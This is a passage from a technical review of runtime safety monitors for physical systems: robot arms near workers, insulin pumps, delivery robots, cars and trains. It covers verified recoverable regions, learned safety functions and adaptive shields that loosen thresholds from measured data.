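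Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and a neural network to locate a person working on the same engine block as a robot arm, which was tightening three screws. When the gap between them fell below the calculated distance, the arm slowed to a speed at which contact would stay within the specification's force and pressure limits. Because the arm did not have to stop, they left the stopping distance, Ss, out of the sum. With the best of four networks, the task took over 15% less time than with a laser scanner, and up to 35% less than when the arm always moved at its lowest speed. The experiment involved one person, one task and ten repetitions per method, so the size of the gain in other settings is uncertain.

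A calculated limit can also be very conservative. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, an arm under the standard rule averaged only 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. The rule assumed that the person kept walking towards the robot at a constant speed. A controller that used the person's measured movement completed 994 laps. Unlike the standard version, it could also swerve around the person, so the use of measured movement explains only part of the difference.

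### The dispute over learned perception

Most installations measure the gap with laser scanners or light curtains, which detect that something is there but not what it is. Whether a neural network may be used instead is disputed, because the layer that protects people would then depend on the network's output.

Supporters point out that a laser scanner cannot tell a trolley from a person or a forearm from a head, although the specification permits more force on some parts of the body than on others. Bricher and Müller got the shortest task times with networks that located individual body parts, even though the better of these networks was slow to compute. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* makes a similar case for workspaces that other robots and driverless vehicles enter, where a robot can be less cautious around a machine than around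 a person. Parma and colleagues add that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people in real time, following a 2022 technical specification. In their own experiments, they measured the person's position with a radar sensor as well as a camera.

Michael Bearman takes the opposite view in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). He argues that warehouses can benefit from AI, but that the system protecting workers should be independent of the AI that steers the robots. The study by Bajrami and colleagues relies on this separation. Their camera only produced a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviewed, so a perception error could worsen the recommendation but not weaken the installed protection. Otherwise, the two companies would not have allowed the camera into a working installation.

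Bricher and Müller's measurements support both sides. Within 4 m of the camera, the networks that located body parts misjudged depth by up to about 15 cm, which a designer can add to Zd. At 6 m, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. The delay between a person appearing and the robot slowing down increased the required distance by up to 1.4 m. One network did not detect the person in certain poses.

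That last failure, missing a person entirely, matters most because the formula has no term for it. Zd covers the error when the network places a person 15 cm too far away. If the network misses the person, there is no distance to compare with the threshold, so a larger Zd does not help. A laser scanner that can override the network would catch such cases. But the network saves time by letting the robot continue where a scanner would slow it down, so a scanner that always overrides it would also remove most of the time saved.

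Supporters therefore need evidence that the network misses people rarely enough, including people in unusual poses or behind obstacles. Bricher and Müller do not claim to have this evidence; they describe their work as a feasibility study and call for several cameras to cross-check detections, more robustness tests, and certification. For now, the case for keeping an uncertified network out of the protective layer is stronger. The 9% gain from a better fixed zone shows that learned perception can still be useful outside that layer.

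### Rules for insulin, with thresholds for each patient

A committee can write one distance formula for all robot arms because they obey the same mechanics, but no comparable formula covers every patient because insulin acts over hours and affects people differently. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues instead took the form of each rule from expert analysis and its numbers from data in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They had developed the idea in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021).

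An artificial pancreas has a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose below 70 mg/dL, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness or death. Too little lets it rise above 180 mg/dL, which damages tissue over time. The monitor sits between the controller and the pump. Because it uses only the sensor readings and the commands, it could supervise a neural network, although the controllers in these tests were conventional.

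The analysis began with the two hazards, too much insulin and too little. The researchers then described the patient's situation by the glucose level, the insulin on board (insulin injected earlier that has yet to take effect), and whether each was rising or falling. They combined these situations with the controller's four possible actions (increase, decrease, maintain or stop the insulin) and kept the combinations that could lead to a hazard, which produced twelve rules. Under one rule, maintaining the dose is unsafe when glucose is below its target and falling while insulin on board is above a threshold β and not falling. When glucose is high and rising, maintaining the dose might provide too little insulin.

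Experts can write such a rule without knowing β. To find it, the researchers simulated faults in the controller, such as by freezing a reading or forcing a value to its maximum, and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. An optimiser then set β so that the rule would flag these runs by the smallest possible margin. Suppose that hazards followed when a patient had 2.1, 2.4 or 3.0 units of insulin on board. A β of 2.0 would catch all three cases. A β of 1.0 would also catch them, but it would raise alarms on many harmless nights, while a β of 2.5 would miss the first two cases.

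During use, the rule that the monitor applies changes with the patient's glucose and insulin readings, but each β keeps the value that the optimiser fitted to that patient beforehand.

### Comparison with fixed guidelines

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitors on ten virtual patients in each of two simulators, Glucosym and UVA-Padova. Each run covered 12.5 hours, from after dinner until the next morning, without meals or exercise. They simulated 8,820 runs with faults in each simulator, and 34% of these led to a hazard in Glucosym and 39% in UVA-Padova. For comparison, they built a monitor from general medical guidelines. It raised an alarm when glucose left the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, changed sharply, or stayed unusually high or low for more than about half an hour.

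| Monitor | Glucosym: missed hazards | Glucosym: false alarms | UVA-Padova: missed hazards | UVA-Padova: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guideline thresholds | 32% | 2% | under 1% | 7% |
| Context rules, unrefined thresholds | 30% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Context rules, refined thresholds | 2% | 1% | 3% | under 1% |

The rules and the refined thresholds contributed differently in the two simulators. In Glucosym, the rules alone hardly reduced the number of missed hazards, and refining the thresholds accounted for nearly all the improvement. In UVA-Padova, the guideline monitor missed the fewest hazards of the three monitors but raised many more false alarms. With a reading every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 7% means about 20 false readings a day, and a rate of 1% means about three. Consecutive false readings may belong to one episode, so the patient would hear fewer alarms than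 that. The researchers intended an alarm to make the patient check the pump's command, so a false one would be more a nuisance than a danger, at least until the patient begins to ignore alarms.

A model-based monitor, which predicted glucose from equations for each patient, did almost as well as the refined rules in the UVA-Padova simulator but missed 34% of hazards in Glucosym. Among these non-neural monitors, only the refined rules performed well in both simulators.

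Refinement mattered even more for a driver-assistance system that follows another car. It reduced the rules' false alarm rate from 29% to below 1%, and the share of hazards they missed from 12% to 5%.

The monitor's accuracy depended heavily on the data used to learn the thresholds. When the researchers learned them from 70% of the patients and tested them on the others, the monitor missed 8% of hazards and had a false alarm rate of 8%. Thresholds learned from each patient's own faulty runs reduced these figures to roughly 0% and 1%, but thresholds learned only from runs without faults missed 27% of hazards. The need for faulty runs is a serious obstacle outside the simulator, because nobody can give a real patient dangerous doses to find the threshold. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating a patient's characteristics from medical examinations or ordinary records, then simulating the faults.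 The thresholds would then depend on how closely the virtual patient resembles the real one.

On average, the refined monitor raised its alarm about 100 minutes before the hazard. Insulin has its strongest effect 60 to 90 minutes after injection, so this warning would usually leave time for a change of dose to work. The two fixed-threshold alternatives, from guidelines and from equations, gave the least warning. The researchers also trained a neural network to estimate the time remaining before a hazard. Discarding alarms with very long estimates removed 44% of false alarms in UVA-Padova and 62% in Glucosym. But the estimates were wrong by 45 minutes on average, so this filter could also discard a genuine alarm.

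The researchers then ran the monitor on recorded data from a clinical trial in which 168 people had used a commercial artificial pancreas for six months. It predicted 99.5% of the episodes of very high or very low glucose. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed hazards and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 in the simulators. The test shows that the rules work on real readings, including days with meals and exercise. It could not show whether an alarm would have prevented an episode, because the monitor had no influence on the doses.

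### From warnings to corrected doses

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023; accepted by a journal in 2025) extended the work from warning to correction. One neural network predicts the patient's glucose, and the system estimates how soon it will leave the safe range. A planning algorithm then looks for a route back to the target range within that time, without changing glucose faster than a body plausibly can. Another network turns the route into insulin doses. In simulation, the system prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for corrections based on rules alone and 52.7% for a purely data-driven method.

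KnowSafe's success rate is higher, but its protective layer is less transparent. Zhou and colleagues had recommended the earlier monitor partly because people could read and verify its twelve rules. In KnowSafe, neural networks both predict the hazard and choose the dose, which raises the same question as the robot dispute. The researchers penalised violations of the medical rules during training, but, as with any learned controller, this does not guarantee that the networks will follow those rules in use.

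Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight types of reinforcement-learning controller to recommend insulin and meals while respecting safety constraints. The recommendations frequently broke those constraints when the controllers were tested on simulated patients not seen in training. They then added a safety filter that forecasts the patient's glucose for each candidate recommendation and penalises those that lead out of range. With the filter, patients' time in the healthy range rose by 13% to 14% for two of the strongest controllers.

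The insulin filter uses the same thresholds for every patient. It acts when it forecasts glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70 to leave room for prediction errors. The filter adapts its forecast to each patient by mixing several learned models of how glucose responds, in the proportions that best fit the patient's recent record. A dose can therefore pass for one patient and fail for another under the same threshold. This avoids the need for data that would be dangerous to collect from each patient, but a poor forecast can let a harmful dose through even when the threshold is right.

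The filter also provides less protection than its thresholds suggest. Its penalty makes risky recommendations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Kwon and colleagues also switch off the forecasting check when measured glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made the filter repeatedly recommend sugar. In that range, the learned controller sets the dose without the filter, even though a wrong dose could turn a mild low into a severe one. Below 60, the filter blocks all insulin and prescribes sugar regardless of any forecast.

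## Safe regions verified in advance and selected at runtime

The distance formula for robot arms is short enough to evaluate in every control cycle, but many machines have no such formula. Their recoverable regions have irregular shapes that only a long computer proof can establish, and a control cycle is too short to run one. Engineers can instead run a proof at design time for each set of conditions they expect, so that the running system only has to select among the verified regions.

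Aircraft researchers have tried the same idea, storing a flight envelope for each common type of failure so that a damaged aircraft can look up the closest one. *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* (2024) lists three drawbacks. The database cannot cover failures nobody predicted, a detailed database is very large, and an envelope interpolated between two stored ones may be inaccurate. The same problems occur in robots and cars.

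### Reachability analysis

The proofs rely on reachability analysis, which calculates where a system could go. A forward reachable set contains every state the system could reach from a given start. A backward reachable set contains every state from which the system could end up in a given target, such as a collision. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that either set can be used to prove a system safe. Engineers can show that the forward set contains no unsafe states, or that the current state is outside the backward set of the unsafe states.

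Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a stationary lorry, and its brakes decelerate it at between 7 and 8 m/s². The forward calculation shows that the car stops after 25 to 28.6 m, short of the lorry. That result covers only this starting state, while the backward calculation gives the boundary between safe and unsafe gaps at every speed.

Forward calculations tend to become too pessimistic as they extend further ahead. The computer has to enclose the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box, which includes some states that the system cannot reach. The next step carries those states forward and encloses the result in a larger box. If a square set of states turns by 45 degrees at each step, each new upright box has twice the area of the last. After ten steps the box would have 1,024 times the area of the true set, which has not grown. Engineers call this the wrapping effect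 and reduce it by using curved shapes that fit more closely and by splitting the problem into small pieces.

### Recoverable regions for each range of curvature

Jäger and colleagues split the problem by path curvature. Their wheeled delivery robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path along a pavement. Curvature is one divided by the radius of a bend, so 0.2 per metre means a radius of 5 m and 0.9 per metre means 1.1 m. The backup controller steers towards a point a short way ahead on the path. Recovery is hardest when the path turns away from the robot.

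The proof has two stages. The researchers first find a small ellipse of offsets and headings close to the path. Inside it, the backup provably draws the robot towards the path at any curvature from a right bend of 0.95 to a left bend of 0.95. This ellipse is much smaller than the full recoverable region, so the researchers extend it in the second stage.

For the second stage, the researchers divide the curvature range into bins, such as 0.85 to 0.95, and the possible offsets and headings into cells. For each bin and cell, the computer calculates every movement the robot could make under the backup controller during the next 3.5 seconds. If the robot always stays within 1 m of the path and ends up inside the ellipse, the cell belongs to the recoverable region for that bin. If not, the computer halves the cell and checks each half, repeating this up to ten times, and leaves out any piece it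 still cannot verify. It also records the longest recovery time. The calculation takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for one version of the backup controller.

While the robot drives, the safety filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. It then estimates which curvature bins the robot could encounter during a recovery, and accepts the action only if the predicted state is recoverable in all of them. If there are several backups, only one needs to pass this test.

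Suppose, for a robot pointing along the path, that the proofs gave these regions:

| Path | Recoverable offsets |
|---|---|
| Left bend | from 0.4 m right to 0.8 m left |
| Straight | from 0.7 m right to 0.7 m left |
| Right bend | from 0.8 m right to 0.4 m left |

A fixed partition has to work on every path, so it can only allow offsets that appear in all three rows, from 0.4 m right to 0.4 m left. If the next few metres contain only a straight and a left bend, the filter can ignore the third row and allow offsets up to 0.7 m to the left. At 0.6 m to the left, the main controller would keep control under the context-dependent rule but lose it under the fixed one.

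The context-dependent region always contains the fixed one, because a state in the fixed region has passed the test for every bin and so also passes for whichever bins lie ahead. If every curvature is possible, the two regions are identical. The extra space is safe only if the list of bins is correct. If the list omits an upcoming right bend, a robot 0.6 m to the left may be unable to recover.

The curvature may also change partway through a recovery. Jäger and colleagues argue that the overlapping regions cover this, because the state has a proof for each bin. That argument seems incomplete, since each proof covers the robot's motion within only one bin. Suppose the robot is to the left of a straight path, the backup turns it sharply right to bring it back, and the path then bends left. The robot began inside both regions, but it is now pointing away from the path, and its new state may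 lie outside the region for left bends.

*Domain of attraction of saturated switched systems under dwell-time switching* (2014) addresses the same difficulty in systems that have limited actuators and switch between modes. A state that starts in the overlap can leave it before the first switch, so the proof needs an extra condition to ensure that the state is back inside a smaller copy of the overlap when the switch happens.

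### Tests in simulation and on the robot

Jäger and colleagues first simulated the same equations they had used in the proofs. They ran four sets of 1,000 drives on random paths whose curvature changed every 1 to 4 m. The main controller was a copy of a backup controller, and they reversed its steering for three seconds to simulate a fault. Looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of the path in every run.

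These runs are some evidence that changes of curvature during a recovery seldom cause trouble. However, some recoveries lasted up to 4.45 seconds, longer than the 3.5 seconds that the proofs cover. A change of curvature or the stricter condition that the robot must meet before the main controller regains control could explain this.

The next tests used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the robot itself. The table gives the largest deviation from circular paths for each look-ahead time, across all the backup configurations tested.

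| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

On the robot, only the 15-step setting kept every configuration within the 1 m limit. At ten steps, each of the two backups stayed within the limit on its own, but using both led to three violations in 43 interventions. The violations occurred when the system switched directly to the faster backup.

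The proofs use equations that leave out wheel slip and motor delays, and the proofs alone did not keep the real robot on the pavement. A longer look-ahead compensates for these omissions by triggering the backup earlier, which adds a safety margin, but designers have to tune its length by trial and error. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and delay in the proofs so that designers no longer have to do this tuning.

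Over 81,749 control cycles of 50 ms each, the filter took an average of 0.028 ms to make a decision, and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case is almost 150 times the average, and the researchers call for a formal timing analysis before anyone relies on these figures. The robot carries a laptop-class Intel processor, so a smaller chip would take longer.

Only three runs used a learned controller, a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. With a 12-step look-ahead on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting brief activations at the start and end of the track. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the filter would fail with such a network, and the network drove well enough that it rarely came near the boundary.

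The filter estimates curvature by fitting a circle to the waypoints around the robot. Using 30 waypoints on each side smooths out noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, so the filter may leave out the bin for that bend and allow actions it should block. Using five tracks sharp bends more closely, but noise then makes the filter intervene needlessly. The researchers used five in the idealised simulations and 30 in the realistic simulator and on the robot. Their physical tests therefore used the setting more likely to miss a bend, although most of those tests were on circles, where curvature is constant.

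None of the tests measures how much the context-dependent regions helped, because every run used them. The comparisons varied only the number of backups, the look-ahead and the condition for returning control. In the first simulations, the robot strayed 0.44 m from the path on average before the filter stepped in when it had two backups, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the single backups. To measure the benefit of context, the researchers would have to repeat the runs with the same backups but use the overlap of all bins instead of the context-dependent region. That region is provably at least as large as the overlap, but the gain on a given route could be any amount, including zero.

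### One safety function for a continuous range of conditions

The number of bins grows quickly when several conditions can change. If the robot's grip and load also mattered, and designers divided each into ten bins, the 100-minute calculation would take about a week. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, avoid bins by making the changing condition an input to a single safety function.

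The function gives the closest the system will come to danger under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. A positive value means the system can stay safe, and a negative value means it may not be able to. For the car behind the lorry, the function is the gap minus v²/2b. With a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s, it gives +5 m on a dry road (b = 8) and −70 m on ice (b = 2). Changing b moves the boundary between safe and unsafe without any recalculation.

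Few machines have a function this simple. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the function's values on a grid. With 100 points per input, three inputs need a million grid points and four need 100 million, so the method is rarely practical beyond about six inputs. Borquez and colleagues instead train a neural network to approximate the function. They need no solved examples for training, because the true function must satisfy a known equation and they can measure the network's error against it.

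In one of their simulations, a vehicle is trying to escape a pursuer when an engine failure halves its maximum turning rate. The vehicle can then no longer be sure of escaping, but updating the function improves its chances. A controller that uses the updated function starts evading at once, and the vehicle is just out of danger when the engine recovers. A controller that still uses the old function continues towards its destination, reacts too late and collides. The researchers also applied the method to a rocket whose landing pad drifts, and to a three-vehicle problem with nine states and three changing collision distances, which is far too large to solve on a grid.

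The condition can also be how reliable a prediction is. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, use a network to predict what a human driver will do, and lower their confidence in it when the driver does something the network had given a low probability. Cutting the confidence to a quarter doubles the spread of actions that the car prepares for. When another driver makes an unexpected U-turn at one simulated junction, the method detects the possible collision two seconds earlier than a version that never lowers its confidence, which is early enough for the car to stop. Earlier systems switched between a few stored regions, which can make the response jump as the confidence changes.

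Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested the benefit of context more directly in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, with a car that has to stay between the edges of a track. They compared a function that takes the friction coefficient as an input with one trained only for a coefficient of 0.92. In simulation, both kept the car on the track in every run at 0.92. The fixed version failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in 33% to 57% of runs at 1.2 and above. The adjustable version never failed when given the correct coefficient, and it was at most 2% slower than versions trained separately for each coefficient.

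This shows that a function designed for one grip level does not carry over to others, but not how the adjustable function compares with a fixed rule designed to be safe at every grip level, the equivalent of overlapping all the bins.

The function also needs an accurate estimate of grip. With a true coefficient of 0.92, errors of about 0.10 did no harm, but with errors of 0.20 the car left the track in 40% of runs when the estimate was too low and 43% when it was too high. The better live estimators in Ojala's simulations were wrong by 0.10 to 0.14 on average, so they would leave little margin. Underestimating grip made the filter apply corrections that could themselves take the car off the track, whereas in the stopping-distance formula an underestimate is always safe.

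A designer who is unsure of the grip therefore cannot simply enter the lowest plausible value. Sahin and colleagues instead tested a version that checks every value within 10% of the estimate and uses the worst result. This keeps only the area shared by the safe regions for all those values, as the delivery robot does with its bins. When the central estimate was correct, this version had no failures, but at a coefficient of 0.6 the car averaged 8.7 m/s instead of 9.5 m/s.

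They also tested the filter on a full-size electric car while a professional driver tried to leave the track. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the track in every session, including those in which the researchers gave the filter a friction coefficient between 0.80 and 1.00 instead of the measured 0.92. All these drives were on dry tarmac. The researchers tested lower grip only in simulation, with coefficients down to 0.4, still about twice that of the icy road in the stopping example.

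### Errors in a learned safety function

A neural network that approximates a safety function will be slightly wrong in places, and where it overestimates safety, it lets a dangerous action through. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) explain why such errors are likely by proving that a function can satisfy the training equation almost everywhere and still overestimate safety. In their simulations of a car among obstacles, a network based on the method of Borquez and colleagues labelled some unsafe states as safe in every setting with more than one obstacle. The car hit something in up to 0.6% of the runs that began in a state the network had labelled safe.

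Their own network is trained to make the safe region as large as possible, with a penalty only for errors that could overstate safety. In nine settings with up to six obstacles nearby, it labelled no unsafe state as safe, to within the accuracy of the reference solution, caused no collisions, and still recognised at least 96.7% of the safe states. This caution excludes more safe states in crowded surroundings. For a simulated drone among many spheres, the network recognised only 79% of the safe states that the researchers could identify.

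Jang and Xiao check the penalty's effect by testing, so they do not claim a formal guarantee. A proof is possible in principle. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) use a solver to search the whole input range for points where the network violates the equation by more than a set amount, and they retrain the network on any it finds. Once the solver proves that none remain, there is a formal limit on the network's error.

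### Constraints given as images

Unlike curvature and grip, some constraints are hard to express as numbers, such as "do not sweep the sweets into this part of the table". *AnySafe* lets users specify such constraints with an image. It relies on a world model, a network trained on recorded camera images and movements to predict what the robot will see next. During training, the software picks random images from those recordings, treats each as forbidden, and learns to avoid it using the world model's predictions.

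The world model's raw output is a poor measure of how similar two situations are, so another network learns to focus on what matters, such as the positions of objects. The researchers then calibrate the threshold on pairs of images they labelled as similar, so that the filter would recognise at least a chosen share of new similar pairs. They chose 90% in the main test with a real robot arm. A higher share makes the filter keep objects further from the forbidden region.

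In a simulated driving test with 50 forbidden positions, the filter was correct about 94% of the time, averaged over safe and unsafe states. Its backup avoided the forbidden area in 92.4% of runs that started from truly safe states. A similar filter trained for one fixed area did so in 90.8%, so accepting any image did not make the filter less safe. A filter that received exact positions instead of images reached 98.8%, which suggests that most of the remaining failures come from working with images.

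On the real arm, a person tried to sweep objects into forbidden regions, and the filter let the objects come too close less than 2% of the time. Three separately trained fixed filters all missed a forbidden region that lay between two others, but this filter recognised it.

The 90% figure covers only the recognition of similar situations. The filter applies the same threshold to its forecast of where the robot is heading, and the researchers assume that forecast errors are small. The filter also cannot protect against a hazard that the world model does not represent, such as the heat of a pan that looks like a cold one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that such filters can behave unsafely when the relevant quantity is missing from the model's internal state.

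*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces the image with a written instruction. One filter performed about as well as several specialised ones. However, it does not guarantee that the robot will obey the instruction, and it did worse with instructions unlike those in its training data.

### Strength of the guarantees, and conditions outside the prepared range

| | What the advance work provides | What it depends on in use |
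|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues | A proof for each cell within each curvature bin | The robot moves as modelled, and the bins include every curvature ahead |
| Borquez and colleagues | An approximate safety function with no formal guarantee | The network is accurate, and the system knows the changing condition |
| *AnySafe* | A calibrated rate of recognising forbidden situations | New images resemble the calibration images, and the forecast is accurate |

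The per-bin proofs give the strongest guarantee because they cover every state in a cell. The calibrated rate in *AnySafe* is a weaker guarantee because it allows a known share of forbidden situations to go unrecognised. But the proofs apply to a simplified robot, and the real one left its 1 m corridor until the researchers lengthened the look-ahead. A network that has no proof but has been tested on the real machine may protect it better than a proof about a poor model.

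All three methods need an additional rule for conditions that nobody prepared for. Jäger and colleagues state that their method works only within the curvature range chosen at design time. If the estimated curvature runs from 0.9 to 1.2, their formula includes only the bin that ends at 0.95 and omits the rest of the estimate. If the whole estimate lies above 0.95, there is no bin to check, and by mathematical convention the overlap of no regions contains every state. A program that followed the formula literally would then accept any action. Designers can prevent this by making the filter treat any curvature outside the range as unsafe, and by planning only paths with gentler bends.

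A learned safety function, like the road classifier on spilled oil, returns a value without warning even when an input is outside its training range. A function trained only on friction coefficients of 0.4 and above, for example, still returns a value for 0.1. Jang and Xiao add a check that compares each input with the training range. In one cluttered scene, their network wrongly labelled 784 grid points as safe, and the check would have flagged all of them because they lay outside that range.

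Such a check is easy for friction or obstacle size, which have a minimum and a maximum. Images have no such limits, and *AnySafe* can adapt only to images like those its world model was trained on. Before accepting a new image as a constraint, the system would need a separate test of whether the image is similar enough to those, and that test would need its own threshold.

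## Thresholds revised from what the system observes

A filter that chooses among regions verified in advance needs a measurement of the condition that separates them, such as curvature or grip. Some conditions have no sensor, such as how well a train's brakes will work with today's load or how large the error is in a robot's learned safety function. The filter can instead revise its threshold using the observed results of the machine's own actions. One method starts with a threshold proven safe in the worst case and relaxes it as measurements rule that case out. Another starts with an unproven, learned safety estimate and tightens the threshold when the estimate turns out to be too optimistic.

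### A safety proof with bounds to fill in

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, developed the first method. A shield is another name for a safety filter. Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x and moves at speed v. In each control cycle, which lasts up to T seconds, the controller either brakes at B or accelerates at A. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

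x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after one cycle of acceleration, and the last is the distance it needs to stop from its new speed. With values from the paper's experiments (v = 30 m/s, A = B = 4 m/s² and T = 1 s), the sum is 30 + 2 + 144.5 = 176.5 m. If less track than that remains, the filter replaces acceleration with full braking. Engineers use proof-checking software to prove once that if the train can stop in time at the start of a cycle, it can also do so at the end, whichever permitted action the learned controller chooses.

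This version assumes that the train does exactly what the controller commands. In the next version, a command u produces an actual acceleration of

a = θu + φ.

The factor θ scales every command and would fall below 1 with a heavy load. The term φ is a constant push, such as the effect of a downhill gradient. The designers know neither value, so the proof contains bounds instead: θ lies between L and H, and φ is at most P. The filter then calculates with the strongest acceleration the command could cause, Hu + P, and the weakest full braking the train could have, LB − P. (For partial braking, where u is negative, the worst case comes from L instead of H. The formula printed in the paper uses H for every command, which would overrate partial braking.)

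The table shows how the bounds affect the distance needed before the train may accelerate fully at 30 m/s. The bounds are invented for illustration.

| Bounds | Weakest braking | Strongest acceleration | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ from 0.8 to 1.2, φ up to 0.5 | 2.7 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² | 263 m |
| θ from 0.95 to 1.05, φ up to 0.1 | 3.7 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² | 191 m |
| θ = 1, φ = 0 | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 176.5 m |

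Nobody has to repeat the proof when the bounds change, because it holds for any bounds that are true.

Feng and colleagues add a requirement that new knowledge may only widen what the filter allows. If a measurement could make the rule stricter, a train with 200 m of track left that was safe under the old rule might not have enough room to stop under the new one, and no action would satisfy the proof. Designers therefore have to prove that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This is easy to show for the train, since raising L or lowering P increases the guaranteed braking and shortens the stopping distance. The software also replaces a bound only when the new value is tighter.

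### From noisy readings to a bound

The train measures its actual acceleration with some random error, so the software adds a margin that the error will almost never exceed to get a safe bound from a reading. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and the designers accept a 1 in 10 million chance that the bound is false, the margin is 5.2 standard deviations, or 1.56 m/s². That is more than a third of the train's full braking, so one reading is almost useless. Averaging 25 independent readings divides the margin by five, to about 0.31 m/s². To bound θ, the software compares readings taken under different commands and divides the change in acceleration by the change in command.

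Every new bound has a small chance of being false. The software subtracts that chance from a safety budget, a total that the designers set beforehand. If the budget is 1 in 10 million and each update uses 1 in 100 million, the software can make ten updates. After that, the bounds stay fixed and the train keeps running under them.

A separate policy, which can itself be learned, chooses when to use the budget and which readings to combine. It may use where and when the train took each reading, but not the reading's value. Otherwise it could take twenty readings and keep only the most favourable one. The software also never reuses a reading in a later cycle, because the train's movements since then may depend on that reading's value. Under these rules, the chance that the train ever breaks its safety limit is at most the budget, provided the equations describe the train correctly and the initial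 bounds are true.

### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks, one of them with two settings. In each, they trained a reinforcement-learning controller without a filter, with an adaptive filter, and with a fixed filter that kept its initial bounds. The controller under the fixed filter still received the improved estimates, so the difference in results between the two filters comes from the threshold and not from the controller's inputs. The return is the total reward per run, averaged over three training runs.

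| Task | Return, no filter | Return, adaptive filter | Return, fixed filter | Training crashes, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

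Neither filter allowed a crash, in training or in the 10,000 test steps that followed. Without a filter, the aircraft controller still failed 25 times on average after training.

The river task shows most clearly how a fixed filter can make a task impossible. A robot has to find a bridge at night, and it can detect the bridge only when its lamp is on and the bridge is within 5 m. Since the bridge could be anywhere along the bank, the robot can never cross under the fixed filter. Its return with that filter is −5.0, which equals 50 steps at a penalty of 0.1 each. With the adaptive filter, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it located the bridge.

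In the aircraft task, half of the approaching aircraft follow the same avoidance rules and will not steer into danger. A radio call and the other aircraft's path each give independent evidence of this, and each is wrong about a non-compliant aircraft once in 10,000 cases. The budget is 1 in 10 million per encounter, so one piece of evidence is not enough. Both are wrong at the same time only once in 100 million cases, so the filter can permit a gentler manoeuvre when both indicate compliance.

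The benefit of new readings depends on how the software uses them. On the single hill, the researchers tried two standard inequalities for turning averaged readings into a bound. Both are valid, but with the looser one, Chebyshev's, the return was 5.4, no better than with the fixed filter. On the irregular tracks, where old readings soon stop being relevant, a policy that used new readings at every step reached 9.6, and one that combined readings over 20 steps before using them reached 8.5. With the noisy sensor, waiting did better, reaching 8.7 compared with 6.4 for using readings at every step. The learned policy reached 9.1 in both settings.

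The size of the budget is a choice about acceptable risk, like the reserve k in the stopping formula. In the aircraft task, the return rose from 6.0 with a budget of 1 in a billion per run to 10.1 with a budget of 1 in 10, without a crash. On the regular tracks, a budget of 1 in 10 led to 124 crashes during training. This is within the guarantee, because there were at least 4,000 training runs.

These tests compare an adjustable threshold with a fixed one designed to be safe in every expected condition, a comparison missing from the grip experiments by Sahin and colleagues. The adjustable threshold gave the better return in all four tasks. The absence of crashes shows that the software behaves as proved, but not that the equations fit a real train, because the simulators satisfy the assumptions of the proofs. Writing the equations and proofs also takes expertise. Of the 32 statements to prove,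 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. The filter added at most 15% to the training time.

### If the unknown quantity changes

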